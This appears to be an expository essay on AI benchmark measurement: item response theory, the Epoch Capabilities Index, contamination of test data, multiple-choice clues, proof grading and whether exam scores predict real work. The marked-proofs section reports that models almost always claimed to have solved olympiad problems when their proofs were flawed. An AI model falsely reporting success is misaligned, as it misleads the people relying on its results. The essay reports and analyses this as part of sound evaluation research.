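Harder questions separate the models' scores again, at least for a while. GPT-6 Astra was about two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on GPQA Diamond, but nearly eight points behind it on Humanity's Last Exam (57.2% against 65.0%). Testers also keep only the most useful part of an exam. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks models on a "Diamond" version of Humanity's Last Exam and on a hard subset of a physics test called CritPt.

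Leading models solved less than 2% of FrontierMath's problems when Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier, missing roughly one of about 40 problems.

Questions at this level are also hard to mark correctly. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42%.

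The answer key may have been wrong for some of the problems that models seemed unable to solve. The correction may also explain part of the rise from under 10% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 88% for Claude Fable 5 a few months later, if the earlier score came from the uncorrected problems. It is very unlikely to explain most of the rise, since well over half of the problems had no known error.

Humanity's Last Exam also has ambiguous questions and errors in its answer key, so nobody knows how much of the remaining 35% a perfect candidate could get. In October, Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI had started an initiative to audit benchmarks.

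Some researchers have turned to unsolved problems, which have no answer key that could contain errors. Epoch AI keeps a list of open problems in mathematics. *Epoch confirms GPT5.4 Pro solved a frontier math open problem* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved one of them, and that Will Brian, the mathematician who had contributed it, confirmed the solution. Three other models then solved it too. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, down from the previous best figure of 240. Such results are much stronger evidence of mathematical ability than another point on an exam, but they make a poor scale, because nobody knows beforehand how hard an open problem is, and a problem is not much use for testing the next model once its solution is published.

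### Joining the exams together

If each exam covers only a short stretch of ability, researchers can try to join the stretches into one long scale. They usually start from item response theory, a family of models that psychologists developed for tests taken by people. One common version gives each test-taker an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, *b*, and puts both on the same scale. It then predicts the chance of a correct answer:

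P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

A test-taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The number *a*, the question's sharpness, sets how quickly that chance rises with ability. If *a* is 1, the chance is 73% for a test-taker one unit above the question's difficulty, 95% for one three units above, and more than 99% for one five units above.

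With this formula, researchers can compare two models that have never taken the same exam, as long as a third model has taken both of their exams. Suppose an old model scores 73% on an easy exam, and a new model scores 73% on a hard one. For simplicity, suppose also that all the questions within each exam are equally difficult and that *a* is 1. A third model, from the years between the two, scores 95% on the easy exam and 27% on the hard one.

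The natural logarithm of *P*/(1 − *P*) converts a score *P* into a distance on the scale. For 95% this gives about 3, and for 27% about −1. The in-between model is therefore about three units above the easy exam and one unit below the hard one, which makes the hard exam about four units harder. A score of 73% puts a model about one unit above whichever exam it took, so the new model must be about four units ahead of the old one, although their scores are identical.

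The same example shows what happens when an exam saturates. The in-between model is two units above the old model and two units below the new one. On the easy exam, the step from old to in-between raises the score from 73% to 95%, but the equally large step from in-between to new raises it only to about 99%. On the hard exam, that second step raises the score from 27% to 73%.

An exam score is therefore a good measure of progress only when models' ability is close to the exam's difficulty. This weakens one of the arguments for preferring exams to the imitation game. Like a win rate in that game, a score on an exam that is too hard can stay near zero while models improve, then rise quickly, as happened with FrontierMath.

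Exam writers can choose how wide a range of difficulty to cover. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on LessWrong, points out that 1,000 questions of similar difficulty measure precisely over a narrow range. Spreading the same number of questions over many levels of difficulty covers a wider range but leaves fewer questions at each level, so the result is noisier.

### Epoch AI's index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied the formula to average scores on whole benchmarks, because results on individual questions often aren't public. It used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out any model with fewer than four scores. A computer then searched for the abilities, difficulties and sharpness values that best reproduced all the scores at once.

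The scores alone don't determine where such a scale starts or how big a unit is, so Ho and colleagues gave the pronoun test WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a sharpness of 1. GPT-4 then scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, for which the formula would predict WinoGrande scores of about 83% and 93%. The abilities of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a margin of error from 0.45 to 0.67.

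Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, now based on 41 benchmarks. Its scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, is at about 142. It scored 78% on a mock version of an American mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath. Neither percentage means much alone, but a single position on the index can account for both because FrontierMath is much harder than the mock competition.

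The index can also measure the pace of progress over longer periods than a single exam can. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI reports that the top score on the index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models of the older kind.

The statistics can also help repair exams. More capable models should do better on a sound question, so if weaker models do better, the answer key may be wrong or the question ambiguous. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes how researchers used measurement theory in this way to look for flawed questions in nine benchmarks. Up to 84% of the questions they flagged were actually flawed.

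### What a position on the scale means

The index is most useful for comparing models. Epoch AI acknowledges that a score of 150 means nothing by itself. Since the scale has no natural zero, a model at 150 isn't "twice as capable" as one at 75. Differences between scores are meaningful, because a gain of a given size multiplies the odds of a correct answer on a given exam by the same factor, whatever the starting score. In principle, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

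However, this equal spacing depends on the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues chose. Someone could stretch the upper part of the scale, adjust the curves to match, and predict exactly the same scores. The order of the models would stay the same, but steady progress could look like acceleration. Claims about which model is ahead are therefore safer than claims about whether progress is speeding up.

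Ho and colleagues looked for a speed-up and found that the pace had almost doubled around April 2024. But when they ran their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. This one is more believable because another group's measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete also suggest a speed-up in 2024.

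Item response theory also assumes that whatever a test measures lies on a single continuum, as Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* explains. That may be nearly true for people taking a well-made exam in one subject, but it is a bigger simplification for language models tested across dozens of subjects. Several Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that required interpreting images. Epoch AI analyzed much the same data and found a second pattern behind the scores, strong programming combined with weak vision and mathematics, which it named "Claudiness".

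Even so, the formula, which rates each model with a single number, accounted for about 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Other data give similar rankings. *Messier* (2026) fitted a simpler version of the formula, with the same sharpness for every task, to AI agents' results on individual tasks. Its ranking of 74 models broadly matched Epoch AI's. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) put 733 versions of models on one scale that runs from MMLU in 2024 to tests of agents in 2026. This agreement suggests that the rankings don't depend heavily on one organization's choice of tests. It doesn't show that the common factor is intelligence, because larger or more heavily trained models could improve on many tests at once for many reasons.

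The result still depends on which benchmarks the index includes. Ho and colleagues think theirs lean towards mathematics and reasoning. They also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice without adding information. Wrong answer keys also affect the index, as does developers' training of models to do well on particular tests. The index doesn't cover abilities that none of its benchmarks measure. GPT-5 scores well above GPT-4.5 on it but won a smaller share of its imitation games, although its conversations were longer.

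Combining the exams also loses the easy comparison with pupils that school exams offer, because Ho and colleagues' scale includes only AI models. To place a typical eighth-grader or a professional chemist on it, researchers would have to have many of them take several of the same benchmarks.

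## Leaked questions, answer options and rewording

A high score on an old exam is weak evidence of a model's ability if its training data included the questions. Language models are trained on a large part of the web, where people post exam papers, worked solutions and discussions of both, so this contamination can raise a score even when nobody meant to cheat.

### What can leak

The most direct leak is a copy of the exact question with its answer. A model that has memorized it can reply without working anything out, much like Block's machine with its stored sentences. If a paraphrase has leaked, the model must recognize the exam question as the same one in different words, but it can still reuse the answer. If only the template has leaked, the model has seen the same problem with other names and numbers. It has to do new arithmetic but not work out which steps to take.

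Developers can search their training data for exact copies of test questions and delete them, but paraphrases are much harder to find. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) tried to remove problems from MATH, a competition mathematics dataset, by matching strings of text. The paper warned that people can post rephrased versions, which this method would miss.

A leak of a given size inflates a high score less than a low one. Suppose a share *L* of the questions has leaked, and the model answers all of those correctly and can solve a share *p* of the rest. Its score is *L* + (1 − *L*)*p*. If half the exam has leaked, a model that scores 60% can solve only 20% of the other questions, but one that scores 95% can solve 90% of them. A model that can solve only half of the unleaked questions would need to have seen 90% of the exam to score 95%.

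A popular exam could realistically have half its questions leaked into a model's training data. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) searched the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, for problems from MATH-500, a widely used selection from MATH. Of the 346 problems long enough to check, 183 had a fifteen-word passage from the middle of the problem in the data. This doesn't show that the answers were there too, or that the model remembered them.

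### Contests held after training

The cleanest way to check for leaked questions is to test models on a new exam. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, provides 30 new problems every February. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that tests models on new contests within hours or days of the problems' release.

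To look for leaks, one study compared models' scores on the 2024 AIME, which had been online for a year, with their scores on the 2025 AIME. One year's exam may be harder than another's, so the study used human contestants' results as a guide. A model that matches a certain percentile of people in one year should match roughly the same percentile in the next. Many models beat this prediction on the 2024 exam by 10% to 20%, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, beat it by about 40%. The gap was much smaller for a less famous contest run by Harvard and MIT students.

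Even a new contest may contain problems similar to ones already online. Balunovic and colleagues found eight such problems in the 2025 AIME, though most were easy and they didn't affect the overall results.

The check also becomes less reliable over time. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) lists scores between 97.1% and 99.2% on the 2026 AIME for three models that anyone can download. By then the problems had been online for nine months, so the models may have been trained on them.

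MathArena has since retired the AIME, and its researchers now write new sets of questions from recent mathematics papers, usually every month. Models answer them without internet access. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered 96.5% of the August questions correctly, 91.5% of September's and 90.4% of October's. Each score has a margin of error of about five or six points, so the decline could be chance. If leaks mattered much, models should do clearly better on sets published before their own release than on later sets, but the paper finds that scores on the two are almost always very consistent. This is good evidence that leaks add little to scores on fresh questions, but it doesn't apply to exams that have been public for years.

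### New twins for old questions

Researchers can check whether an old exam has leaked by writing a new one that is as similar as possible and seeing whether scores fall. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. People wrote the 1,205 new problems without help from a language model, and the researchers matched the two sets for the number of steps and the size of the answers.

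They also used people to test how well the new problems matched the old ones. When shown four old problems and a new one, people picked out the new one 22% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. People solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new set was no harder for them.

The worst-affected models scored about eight points lower on the new problems than on the old ones, while the leading models of 2024 did about equally well on both. Models that were more likely to generate the old problems' text tended to drop more, which suggests that they had memorized some of it. But even Phi-2, a small model that dropped six points, solved over half of the new problems, so the leak had inflated its score but was not the main reason for it.

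*Excess Separability* (2026) lists other possible reasons for such a gap. The new problems may be harder in a way that nobody controlled for, or a model may have adapted to the old set's style without memorizing its questions. The results with people make the first reason less likely, though problems that are no harder for people could still be harder for a model.

The leading models may have had no gap because their developers filtered the data better, or because the models could solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one of its models.

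### James and his letters

In one GSM8K problem, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the question is how many pages he writes in a year. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. A model that gives this answer may have calculated it or reproduced it from its training data.

If only the name changes, from James to Maria, the answer is still 624, so the new version tests only whether the model depends on the exact wording. If Maria writes five pages to each of three friends, the answer becomes 5 × 3 × 2 × 52 = 1,560. The stored answer is now wrong, but a model that has learned the template can still multiply the new numbers.

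If the problem about James also said that two of the pages he writes each week are on blue paper, the answer would still be 624. A model that treats every number as relevant might subtract two pages a week and answer 10 × 52 = 520. The extra sentence tests whether the model can tell which facts matter. A wrong answer wouldn't prove that the problem had leaked, since a pupil used to school problems in which every number matters could make the same mistake.

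In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made such changes systematically. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, generated 50 versions of each and tested 25 models. Changing the numbers affected scores more than changing the names did. Most models did better on the original problems than on a typical new set, though the difference was negligible for GPT-4o. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered scores by up to 65%. The researchers suggested that language models copied reasoning steps from their training data and weren't capable of genuine logical reasoning.

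Part of their evidence is weaker than it looks. One model's score varied by more than 12 points between its best and worst sets of 100 questions, and another's by about 15. But a model with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly would typically show a gap of about 18 points across 50 such sets through luck alone.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examined the effect of the new versions on 20 models and found it statistically significant for only eight. The new versions tended to contain larger numbers, which explained some or all of the decline in several cases. Only two models seemed to rely purely on learned patterns. This reanalysis undermines the general claim about reasoning, but the large effect of irrelevant clauses needs a separate explanation.

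The newest models still aren't perfectly consistent. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of individual questions correctly at high effort, but got every question right in only 92.4% of the families of related questions. At low effort, the figures were 94.9% and 74.3%. At both settings it got at least one question right in every family, so the failures look more like lapses than missing knowledge. An exam with only one question from each family would miss most of these failures.

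### Finishing the question

Researchers can test for memorized questions more directly by giving a model the first part of a question and checking whether it produces the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tried this with Qwen2.5, a family of Chinese models. One prompt stopped after "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question word for word, asking how many such *n* make 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power, and then correctly answered 7. Meta's Llama produced a different question, about divisors. The opening words give no hint of 2²⁴, so the problem was almost certainly in Qwen's training data.

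Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen completed none of the problems in a newer set.

This leak had also misled researchers. Several teams had been puzzled when Qwen's MATH-500 score improved even though they rewarded its answers at random during training. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with newly generated arithmetic problems, and random rewards produced no reliable improvement. They concluded that the training had helped Qwen retrieve answers it had memorized.

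The completion test can also give false alarms. Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find *m* + *n*", which a model can guess. When Anand gave seven models the first 80% of each 2026 AIME problem, they reproduced the exact ending 6.2% of the time, although all seven were older than the contest. They never did so when given 60% or less of the problem, so such false alarms don't cast doubt on the main Qwen result.

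A model trained on leaked problems can also pass the recitation test. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-Math further, and the resulting models showed almost no sign of reciting MATH-500. They may have kept some benefit from the leaked problems after losing the ability to repeat them.

It is therefore hard to show this way that the newest models haven't memorized the questions. *KMMMU* (2026) gave three leading models the first 35% of the text of Korean exam questions, sometimes with the exam's name and year as a hint. The models mostly refused or continued inaccurately. The inaccurate continuations suggest that they weren't reciting the questions, but a refusal doesn't show whether a model remembers anything.

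### Answering from the options

The options in a multiple-choice question can reveal the answer even if the question has never leaked. Aristo did better than random guessing when it saw only the options, and *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that models can often answer questions from popular benchmarks without seeing the question.

Newer models differ widely in how well they can answer multiple-choice questions from the options alone. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested this on 8,128 legal questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 24 points above a baseline that allowed for its answering habits, GPT-5.4 scored 10.5 points above its own baseline, and three other models scored about three points or less above theirs. The researchers found no evidence that the models were remembering the questions, but they couldn't rule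 it out.

Using the options in this way can take real knowledge. A model that sees only 23, 32, 46 and 64 might guess that the question is about human chromosomes and choose 46. That guess requires some biology, but it would be wrong if the question were about a sperm cell.

Clues in the answer options make a high score less impressive. Suppose a model scores 49% when it sees only the options, about 24 points better than guessing, and 90% when it also sees the questions. If the clues also give it 49% on the questions it couldn't otherwise answer, it can answer about 80% of the questions without clues or guessing. The usual correction for guessing would give 87%.

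The simplest remedy is to remove the options. In answer matching, the model writes its own answer, and a second model checks it against the correct one. The 2025 study found that answer matching changed the rankings of several models significantly, and that multiple-choice scores agreed poorly with human marking. GPQA Diamond is multiple-choice, so this doubt applies to leading models' scores of above 90% on it. It doesn't apply to the AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999.

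### Marked proofs

A model can still find the right number by bad reasoning, such as assuming that a pattern in a few small cases always holds. The USA Mathematical Olympiad requires proofs, so such reasoning earns few marks. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on the six problems of the 2025 contest, starting within hours of the problems' release. Each model tried every problem four times, and two people with olympiad experience marked each solution.

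Seven of the eleven models scored below 5%, and the best scored 30%, although leading models were by then rivalling top contestants on the AIME. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, but their proofs often dismissed essential steps as trivial or relied on patterns from small cases. One model worked out that every even number satisfied the condition in a problem, then gave 2 as its final answer, probably because its training had rewarded single numerical answers.

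Scores rose sharply within a year. In December 2025, the official graders of the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates, gave a DeepSeek system's solutions 86%, which would have put it among the top three contestants. On the USA Mathematical Olympiad of March 2026, Dekoninck and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 98.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 47.0%. Gemini and Claude came out before the contest, so they can't have learned from its solutions, but GPT-5.5 came out after it. Claude Opus 4.6 got a nearly perfect score on that year's AIME, so a model could still be much worse at writing proofs than at finding answers.

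False claims of success have also become rarer. MathArena now asks models to prove statements that recent papers have shown to be false. None of GPT-6 Astra's 168 responses to the August questions claimed a proof. Of these, 77 called the statement false and 91 said the model couldn't prove it. A model that always gave up would also make no false claims, so MathArena also gave GPT-6.1 Sol true versions of the September statements. It claimed a full proof in 66% of its attempts at the true statements and 2% of its attempts at the false ones.

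### How much of today's scores is left to explain

Leaked questions and answer options can explain very little of the best models' current performance in competition mathematics. Two Chinese companies announced perfect scores on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the problems were new and required proofs, with no answer options. A model might still have seen a similar problem or learned a useful method, but human contestants prepare in the same way.

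Those results on new olympiad problems don't show that models haven't seen the law or chemistry questions in older exams such as MMLU and GPQA, which have been public for years. Leaks probably have little effect on a leading model's score, since a model that scores 95% must be able to answer most of the unleaked questions unless nearly the whole exam has leaked. But the best models are often only a point or two apart on these exams, so even a small leak could change their ranking. Leaks could distort weaker models' scores much more, as the 2024 AIME showed.

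Measuring how much leaked questions inflate scores on an old exam would require a new, closely matched exam, which takes a lot of work to make. Zhang and colleagues started with 2,108 new arithmetic problems and discarded over 900 to get a set that was correct and closely matched. A matching exam for GPQA would need specialists to write and check graduate-level questions.

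## Whether an exam score means the same for a machine as for a person

If a model scores well on a new exam without help from leaked questions or clues in the answer options, the score shows that it can answer those questions. The score still may not justify what a teacher would conclude about a pupil with the same score, because the teacher also relies on facts about pupils.

### Why a short exam works for people

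An exam asks a few dozen of the thousands of questions an examiner could ask about a subject. Teachers nevertheless take a good mark as evidence that the pupil could answer most of the others. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake. The paper uses "keystone" to mean a minimal set of questions that people can answer correctly only if they have understood the concept.

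*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarizes more than a century of research showing that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. A single statistical factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in their scores, and it also predicts how well people do at work and in education. An employer who hires someone with good grades for a job the exams never covered is relying on this pattern.

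None of this follows from the exam questions. It is a finding about people, and it may not be true of machines, as Davis argued about everyday knowledge.

### What people and models find hard

We expect a pupil who gets nine out of ten hard questions right to make almost no mistakes on the easy ones, as item response theory predicts. But this prediction works for a machine only if questions that are easier for people are also easier for the machine.

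Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, checked this with more than 20 language models and four sets of questions whose difficulty for people was already known. One set had 667 questions from the American medical licensing exam, each tried by more than 300 medical students. The others came from Cambridge English reading tests and the SAT. The researchers used the models' right and wrong answers to work out how hard each question was for the models. The resulting difficulty ranking matched the students' poorly, and many questions that students found hard were trivial for the models.

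The match was better, but still poor, when the researchers showed the models the correct answers and asked them to estimate each question's difficulty. Those estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.28 with the students' results, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The correlation was 0.41 for SAT mathematics but only 0.13 for the medical questions. More capable models weren't reliably better at estimating difficulty, and the models' estimates were closer to each other than to the students' results.

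Part of the mismatch in the models' own results could be noise, since strong models miss so few questions that a few errors can change the order of difficulty. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites research that found more agreement, in which models that simply took a test preserved much of the human order of difficulty, though how much varied widely between subjects and tests. How hard a question is for people is therefore some guide to how hard it is for models, but not enough to assume that a model can answer the easy questions because it answered the hard ones.

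The clearest examples are tests that ordinary people find easy. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) compares models with groups of people, from average adults to committees of specialists. Most people get nearly everything right on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, but do little better than guessing on graduate science questions like those in GPQA. Many models show the opposite pattern. A single scale can't rank most people above these models on puzzles and below them on science questions, so the researchers fitted four scales, including one for each of these two kinds of test.

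In the summer of 2026, the best models scored higher than every group of people on the science scale. On GPQA Diamond, for example, the best model scored 94.6%, specialists in the relevant field scored 81.2%, and skilled people without that training scored 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing. On the puzzle scale, the best models probably scored higher than average adults but lower than the specialists.

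The models' place on the puzzle scale is uncertain. The researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and test, so they had to add assumptions, such as that specialists are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even with those assumptions, the best models scored below the average adult on puzzles in four of the ten runs. But the contrast between the two kinds of test doesn't depend on the assumptions, because it is visible in the raw scores. We can safely assume that a person who beats specialists at graduate chemistry can also solve puzzles that most adults can do, but a model has to be tested on both.

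### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues ask whether models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't. They call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages supposedly built to impress visitors. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it chose a word that didn't rhyme, though it recognized this when asked about the result.

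To find out how common this is, the researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Each model first had to define a concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. It then had to say whether given examples fitted the concept, produce its own example, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. The table shows how often models got these tasks wrong after defining the concept correctly, for the model with the fewest mistakes overall, the one with the most, and all seven together.

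| Task | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen2-VL | All seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | about 25% | 33% | about 28% |
| Producing an example | 23% | 62% | 40% |
| Editing an example | 29% | 52% | 40% |

The paper's overall classification figure of 0.55 is the error rate doubled, so that 1 means the model did no better than guessing between yes and no.

These error rates are high for models that could define the concepts almost perfectly. They are good evidence that a correct definition was a poor guide to whether these models could use a concept. It is less clear, for several reasons, that they show that exams are invalid for machines.

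One objection is that few teachers would accept a definition as proof of understanding, since a student may have learnt it "parrot fashion", as Turing put it. A physics exam mostly asks candidates to apply ideas, so it is already closer to the tasks the models failed. Mancoridis and colleagues tried to answer this objection by also requiring several correct classifications before counting a model as having passed. This only modestly increased how often a model that passed went on to answer ten more questions about the concept correctly, which they counted as understanding it. That is a strict standard, since a student with a 90% chance of getting each question right would get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

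The experiment also didn't measure how people do on the same tasks. The researchers argue, with convincing examples, that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make the mistakes seen in the experiment. But the important comparison is with people who can *define* the concepts, some of whom may not be able to use them. Noriko Arai, who directed the Todai Robot project, thought many schoolchildren take in facts without understanding them. If students who could define a Nash equilibrium also misapplied it 28% of the time, the result would show a weakness in using definitions to test anyone's understanding.

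The theory is also stricter than it needs to be. Mancoridis and colleagues say that exams designed for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts as people do. That condition is sufficient but not necessary, because an exam can also expose a mistake that no person would make. A model that thought a haiku had eleven lines would be wrong in a very unusual way, but it would still fail to define a haiku. An exam's validity for models depends on whether they have misunderstandings that it doesn't expose.

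The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and a further check suggests that the problem varies a lot between models. The researchers asked models for an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked them whether it fitted the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and OpenAI's o3-mini about 1.5%.

In another experiment, models answered a question from MMLU, wrote related questions, answered those and then marked the answers. The marks were wrong about 31% of the time overall, and about 33% of the time for o3-mini. The researchers call this a lower bound on potemkin understanding. But the rate depends heavily on the procedure, since o3-mini was almost perfectly consistent by the other measure. Applying any of these percentages to current models without repeating the tests would be unwise.

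### From the exam to the job

Researchers can check whether an exam score predicts performance elsewhere, even if nobody can agree on what understanding is. The best-known professional exam result for a language model is GPT-4's score of 297 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which American law graduates take to qualify as lawyers. According to Tech Brew (2024), that score passes in every jurisdiction that uses the exam. OpenAI said GPT-4 placed in about the top 10% of test-takers.

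Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, questioned GPT-4's reported percentile. It came from a comparison with people who took the exam in Illinois in February, many of whom were retaking it after failing the previous July. Martínez estimated that, compared with first-time takers, GPT-4 was at the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who first calculated the percentile reject Martínez's lower estimate.

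GPT-4's score is the same on either account, so the dispute is about which people to compare it with. The difference between its results on the essays and on the whole exam matters more for predicting legal work, because lawyers write arguments and rarely answer multiple-choice questions. But neither percentile shows how well GPT-4 would advise a client. Finding that out requires a study of people using a model for a real purpose.

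*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports such a study with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read a description of a medical problem and imagined having it at home. They then named the conditions it might be and chose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

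When the researchers gave them the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases. People who used other methods did better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as people who used other methods.

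The researchers also tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for people, but these scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions about a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

The conversations help explain why. An exam question gives the candidate the relevant facts, but patients often don't know which facts are relevant. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers examined closely, the user's first message left out necessary information. Each model mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of its conversations, but only a third of the conditions the models suggested were correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking out the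 correct ones. In one extreme case, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

A doctor who has passed a licensing exam has normally also learned to question patients and make sure they know what to do next, so the result is informative about doctors even if the exam doesn't test those skills. These models had much of the knowledge but lacked the other skills, so their exam scores were a poor guide to how useful they would be.

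The models in the study are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information. Because the study tested only three models, the weak correlation is mainly a comparison between medical topics, and it can't show whether a model with a higher exam score would help patients more than one with a lower score. Testing the models in simulated conversations didn't solve the problem, because the results with language models playing patients were better than those with real people and only weakly correlated with them.

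Results on professional tasks show a similar gap between knowledge and work. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* includes a scale for long tasks, such as those in the software engineering test SWE-Bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index. By late August 2026, the best models had reached roughly the level of a skilled generalist on this scale. Models had been ahead of every human group on science questions since 2023, but the researchers think this lead reflects breadth of recall more than the ability to do science.

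Anyone who had predicted models' working ability in 2023 from their science scores, as we might for a person, would therefore have been about three years too early. The researchers expect the best models to overtake committees of specialists on long tasks by mid-2027, although the human results on that scale come from only a few measurements.

### Why models' scores rise together

There is also strong evidence that models' abilities are correlated. Epoch AI compared models' rankings on different benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and almost as high, at 0.68, for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. A model that outperforms others on a mathematics exam will therefore usually outperform them on a programming test too.

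Psychologists measure this kind of pattern by looking for a single factor that accounts for as much of the variation in scores as possible. In the simplest case, *k* tests all have the same correlation *r* with one another, and the share that the first factor accounts for is:

share = (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

With five tests, the share is 20% if the correlation *r* is 0, 60% if it is 0.5, and 90% if it is 0.875.

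Krakauer found that a single factor explained 90% of the variation in 19 language models' scores on five benchmarks, compared with the 40% to 60% typical of people. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), by Ilić and Gignac, reports 66% in a much larger sample of models. The comparison with people is rough because the percentage depends on the number of tests. If every pair of tests had a correlation of 0.5, five tests would give 60% and twelve would give 54%. That difference is too small to explain the 90%, so on these measures models' abilities correlate at least as strongly as people's.

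This is partly because newer models are better than older ones at almost everything. Similarly, shoe size would be strongly correlated with vocabulary in a school with pupils aged five to eighteen, because both increase with age. When Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time, the share fell only from 90% to 77%, but what remained could still reflect differences in models' size and training.

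The pattern may also be weakening. On four benchmarks, the share was 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among those released after reasoning models appeared. The later group had only four models, so this is at most a hint. Studies that use other models and benchmarks have found two or three factors. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes this disagreement mainly to changes in which models researchers test and to the limited range of benchmarks.

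Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible causes of the common factor in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them because their customers want all of them, much as a decathlon coach trains athletes in each event separately. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

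In the deep world, a model with high exam scores should do well on a task that no developer has trained for, but in the contingent world it may not. Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent world in "Claudiness", the Claude models' mix of strong programming and weaker mathematics, and stronger evidence in how much developers spend on specialized training data. Epoch AI proposes testing models on something unusual, but outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model because they don't know what it was trained on.

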